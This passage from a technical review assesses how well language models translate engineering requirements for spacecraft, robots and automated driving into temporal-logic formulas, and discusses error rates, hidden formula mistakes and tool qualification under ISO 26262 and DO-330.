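Ma and colleagues tested Req2LTL, which builds a tree before the formula, on 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems. One turns the solar panels or the whole craft towards the Sun, and the other controls the thrusters and fuel flow. Two members of a team of aerospace engineers and verification researchers translated each requirement independently, and a senior engineer reviewed the final formulas.

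The requirements averaged 43.7 tokens, almost three times as long as the academic sentences the team used for comparison. About 63% of them had at least two layers of nesting, compared with 10% of the academic sentences. The table shows the share of correct formulas for three methods, all using GPT-4o.

| Method | Academic sentences | Spacecraft requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Req2LTL | 94.5–96.7% | 88.4% |
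| NL2TL, adapted as a prompt | 96.0–96.5% | 65.2% |
| nl2spec, without user edits | 89.7–91.2% | 56.3% |

The real drop is probably larger than the table shows, because the academic test required a formula to match the reference text exactly, while experts in the spacecraft test also accepted equivalent formulas. Even with this more lenient scoring, NL2TL scored about 31 points lower on the spacecraft test and nl2spec about 34 points lower. Req2LTL dropped only 7 points, though its prompt includes examples of patterns common in industrial requirements, which may have helped.

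GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better with a plain prompt. The test's more lasting limitation is that it left out requirements with explicit deadlines, which are the ones an engineer would need STL for.

### Requirements from public documents

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* drew its 15 requirements from seven public specifications, some from industry and some from universities. The share of LTL formulas that were correct on the first attempt ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2. With only 15 requirements, the ranking is uncertain, because always getting one wrong lowers a model's score by almost 7 percentage points.

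The researchers' difficulty ratings predicted the results poorly. All six models were right every time on a "hard" requirement to retry a failed connection until one of several conditions stopped the attempts. They were right only 17% of the time on the "medium" manual-override requirement discussed earlier. The retry requirement has an explicit trigger and end, but readers of the override requirement must work out what "except" forbids.

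*Automatic Translation* also reports that the models often packed several conditions into one proposition, or worded it so specifically that no other requirement could use it. This matters once a project has many formulas, because a solver can then miss conflicts between them, as it can when a condition and its negation are written as separate propositions.

### Finding the requirements first

Both of these studies gave the model one requirement at a time. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a prose description of a system, and the model has to find the requirements itself. The three descriptions cover robots that deliver coffee, robots that transport goods with a human guide, and robots that work in a factory. The scenarios are inspired by the literature, so the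 study tests the approach on unstructured text but not on real project documents.

The system sends its formulas to UPPAAL, a verification tool that runs many simulations and estimates how likely a property is to hold. The formulas use a small part of MITL, a timed logic from which STL developed. Each states that a condition comes true within a given time, as in F[0,60](coffee delivered), and none has nested temporal operators.

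| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Extract requirements from the description | missed 28 of 71 |
| Decide which ones UPPAAL can check | 63 of 71 decisions correct |
| Translate them into queries | 56 of 72 judged correct |

In the guided-transport scenario, the model missed 15 of 26 requirements, including constraints on battery charge and human fatigue. It also added a requirement for a safe following distance, which sounds sensible but wasn't in the description. A reviewer who checks the formulas one by one could spot the addition but might miss the omitted battery constraint, because there is no formula for it.

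Tagliaferro and colleagues gave each step the correct, hand-made input, so errors could not carry over from one step to the next. If errors at the three steps were independent, only about 44% of the requirements would pass through all three correctly (0.61 × 0.94 × 0.78). The 0.78 may be too high, because only 25 of the queries counted as correct matched the reference text, and the other 31 were judged correct by a language model. In the factory scenario, the model accepted all 25 queries it assessed.

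### Engineering text in STL

For STL, the closest tests are DeepSTL's 14 requirements from the literature and the roughly 200 hand-written requirements in STL-Bench. Neither shows how a model would handle a company's own documents.

Traffic law is a promising source of real text. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that STL suits traffic rules because robustness measures how far a driver departs from a rule, for example when briefly exceeding the speed limit to avoid an obstacle. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) lists TR2MTL, a 2024 system that uses a language model to translate traffic rules into MTL.

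*SanDRA* (2025) is more cautious. A language model proposes driving actions, and a program checks them against traffic rules that earlier researchers had formalised. The paper avoids relying on rules in the prompt because the model might misinterpret them.

One of the rules shows how much a translator has to add. German law requires drivers to keep a distance that is generally "large enough" to stop safely if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. The formal version is:

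safe distance = v·t + v²/(2a) − w²/(2b)

Here v and w are the speeds of the car and the vehicle ahead, a and b are how hard each can brake, and t is the reaction time. If both travel at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and brake equally hard, the distance is 25t. A reaction time of 0.3 seconds gives 7.5 metres, and one second gives 25 metres. The quoted rule contains none of these numbers, so a model asked to translate it would have to find them elsewhere or guess. A car 15 metres behind a lorry would pass with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and fail with one second.

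### When a formula goes straight to a machine

In some systems, a program acts on the generated formula directly. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, use STL to create dangerous traffic situations for testing self-driving software. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model turns a description of a crash type into a set of STL formulas. Each formula is labelled with the vehicle whose movements it may change.
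2. A checker looks for errors and returns them to the model for repair.
3. An optimiser starts from ordinary traffic and changes it as little as it can to satisfy the formulas. It moves the attacking vehicle first and then works out how the car under test should respond.
4. A monitor checks the result against the same formulas.

Programs that share no code with the formulas then check whether the scenario is valid, meaning that the threat occurs and the car under test can avoid a collision.

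Six recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote STL formulas for 14 crash types. The judges accepted 152 of 698 attempts, or 22%. When the models wrote program code for the optimiser instead of STL, the judges accepted 100. However, on the comparison the team had chosen in advance, STL led by only 4 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

The 22% measures task success, and nobody scored the formulas. An attempt can fail because the starting traffic doesn't suit the crash type, even if the formula is right. For several crash types, about half the attempts succeeded with one piece of traffic and none with another. The drafts clearly mattered too. Among the 75 pairs of drafts for the same description and traffic in which at least one draft succeeded, 52 had one success and one failure.

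The checker rejected 111 first drafts, 61 of which could not run. These drafts led to 3 valid scenarios without repair and 15 with it, but most of the corrected drafts still failed.

One mistake was especially common. Of the 543 failed attempts that reached the optimiser, 408 involved a road requirement that it couldn't satisfy. Typically, the formula said that the attacking vehicle must always be on the same road as the car under test:

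G[0,5](attacker is on the test car's road)

This makes sense when a car cuts in from the next lane, but a car that crosses at a junction starts on a side road, so it violates the formula at time 0.

### Why a successful task can hide a wrong formula

Some of these faulty formulas still produced good scenarios. Zeng and colleagues show six examples that passed the independent judges, but the monitor rejected three because the attacker had come from another road. The optimiser had satisfied enough of the other formulas to create the intended danger. Someone counting only valid scenarios would count those three specifications as successes, although they forbid the situation they were supposed to describe.

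A planner can hide the opposite kind of error. Suppose a robot must reach a blue area within 60 seconds without entering a green one, and the model writes only F[0,60](blue), which leaves out the green area. If the shortest route avoids the green area from nine out of ten starting points, the robot will still meet the requirement in 90% of runs. The error shows only when the shortest route crosses the green area.

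A controller that satisfies its formula is no evidence that the formula was translated correctly, either. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* turns commands into LTL and then into controllers for a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that moves between coloured regions. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly translated 48% of the commands and 68% of sentences with placeholders instead of regions. Only the correct translations were used to build controllers. The program found a controller for 97% of those it supported, and every controller satisfied its formula.

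That perfect score shows only that the synthesis program works, since no wrong translation reached it. The full system asks the user to approve an English version of each formula before it builds a controller, but the experiment didn't test how many errors users would catch.

### What safety standards ask of a tool

Safety standards already deal with software tools that can make mistakes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) lists confidence in software tools among the supporting requirements of ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles. The newer ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI that forms part of the vehicle. A model that drafts formulas for engineers is a development tool, so ISO 26262's tool requirements are more relevant.

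Under ISO 26262, engineers consider whether a faulty tool could introduce an error into the vehicle or fail to detect one. If it could, they assess how likely the rest of the development process is to prevent or catch the tool's mistake. If they are highly confident that it would, the tool needs no qualification. Otherwise they have to qualify it, for example by systematically testing it for its intended use. The appropriate qualification methods also depend on how dangerous a failure of the vehicle function would be.

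A formula drafted by a model can introduce an error or fail to catch one. The rear-brake formula without its reverse-gear condition would introduce an error if used in a controller, and the antenna formula with the misplaced bracket would miss one if used in a test program. Whether such a model should be used therefore depends on how its formulas are checked, and tests on labelled runs would justify its use better than an engineer's approval.

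In aviation, DO-330 describes how to qualify a tool, and it accompanies the software standard DO-178C. A tool needs qualification when it replaces, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output in the normal way. The required effort depends on how critical the software is and on what the tool's mistakes could do. For a formula-drafting model, the cases would probably look like this:

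| Use of an unverified formula | Possible harm | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A program generates flight software from it | puts an error into the software | 1, the most demanding |
| It tests the software, and engineers skip another check as a result | misses an error that the other check might have found | 2 |
| It tests the software alongside all the usual checks | misses an error | 3 |

If engineers verify every formula as thoroughly as they would one written by hand, the model needs no qualification, but the effort shifts to verification.

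Qualifying the model would be difficult. Its developers would have to specify what the tool must do and show that it does it. This is feasible for FRET's fixed rules, but a language model accepts any English sentence, and its output varies. In *Automatic Translation*, two formulas that GPT-5.2 wrote for the same requirement had the same structure in only 37% of cases, although some formulas with different structures were equivalent. A provider can also replace a model, and test results for the old version may not apply to the new one.

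### Do drafts save work?

The main argument for drafting formulas with a model is that experts in temporal logic are scarce and expensive, so many organisations formalise few requirements or none. With a draft, an engineer has something to correct. Experts using Req2LTL's tree diagrams corrected all 13 of its wrong spacecraft formulas within 10 minutes. But the evaluation had already identified those formulas as wrong, so the result doesn't show how long it takes to find the wrong formulas.

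Suppose an expert needs 20 minutes to write a formula and 10 to check it. If 75% of a model's drafts are right, checking each draft, then rewriting and rechecking the wrong ones, takes an average of 17.5 minutes per formula, compared with 30 by hand. The saving depends on the check catching every error. None of these studies measured how long the whole process takes.

The LTL studies showed that experts don't always write correct formulas, so the comparison shouldn't assume they do. Formulas written by hand need testing too, and an organisation that tests them properly can use the same tests on a model's drafts.

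Drafting a formula can also expose a vague requirement. One spacecraft requirement is that the control system begin adjusting its heading "as soon as possible" after a command. Req2LTL translated this as F, which permits any delay, while the experts wanted the adjustment to start at the next time step. An STL formula would need a deadline, and seeing F[0,?] in a draft gives an engineer good reason to ask for one, which is useful even if the engineer then discards the formula.

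The argument against drafting formulas with a model is that it produces plausible errors faster than people can find them. At its reported speed, ReasonSTL could translate 500 requirements in under four minutes. Checking each formula for ten minutes would take 83 hours, and about half would be wrong if the requirements resembled those in STL-Bench. A team under pressure might skim the formulas, leaving the project with 500 formal requirements that look more trustworthy than the original sentences.

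Ye and colleagues consider ReasonSTL too inaccurate for unsupervised use in safety-critical systems and describe it as a drafting assistant. They want domain experts to review its formulas, compare them with the assumptions about the system, and validate them with formal methods before use. *Automatic Translation* is more optimistic about current models but also recommends that people check complex requirements, especially where the formula contains an implication.

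Drafting formulas with a language model therefore makes most sense when a project already has the simulations, labelled runs and experts to test them. It is much harder to justify when the aim is to avoid needing those resources.

### Keeping requirements confidential

Like LTLGuard, ReasonSTL uses a small open model so that companies can keep confidential requirements on their own computers. Ye and colleagues ran the trained model on a single graphics processor. Confidentiality also kept Ma and colleagues from publishing their spacecraft requirements, so other teams cannot check the 88.4% result or test newer models on the same sentences.

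Open models, whose weights anyone can download, were less accurate than closed ones in these tests, but the gap varied. With Req2LTL's step-by-step method, DeepSeek-V3 got 86.6% of the spacecraft requirements right, close to GPT-4o's 88.4%. The gap was wider with a plain prompt, where DeepSeek-V3 got 34.8% and GPT-4o got 43.8%. On the 15 public requirements, an open Llama model from NVIDIA scored 69% on the first attempt, compared with 83% for GPT-5.2.

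A local model also helps with safety work because the company decides when to change it. Test results for one version remain valid as long as engineers keep using that version in the same way.
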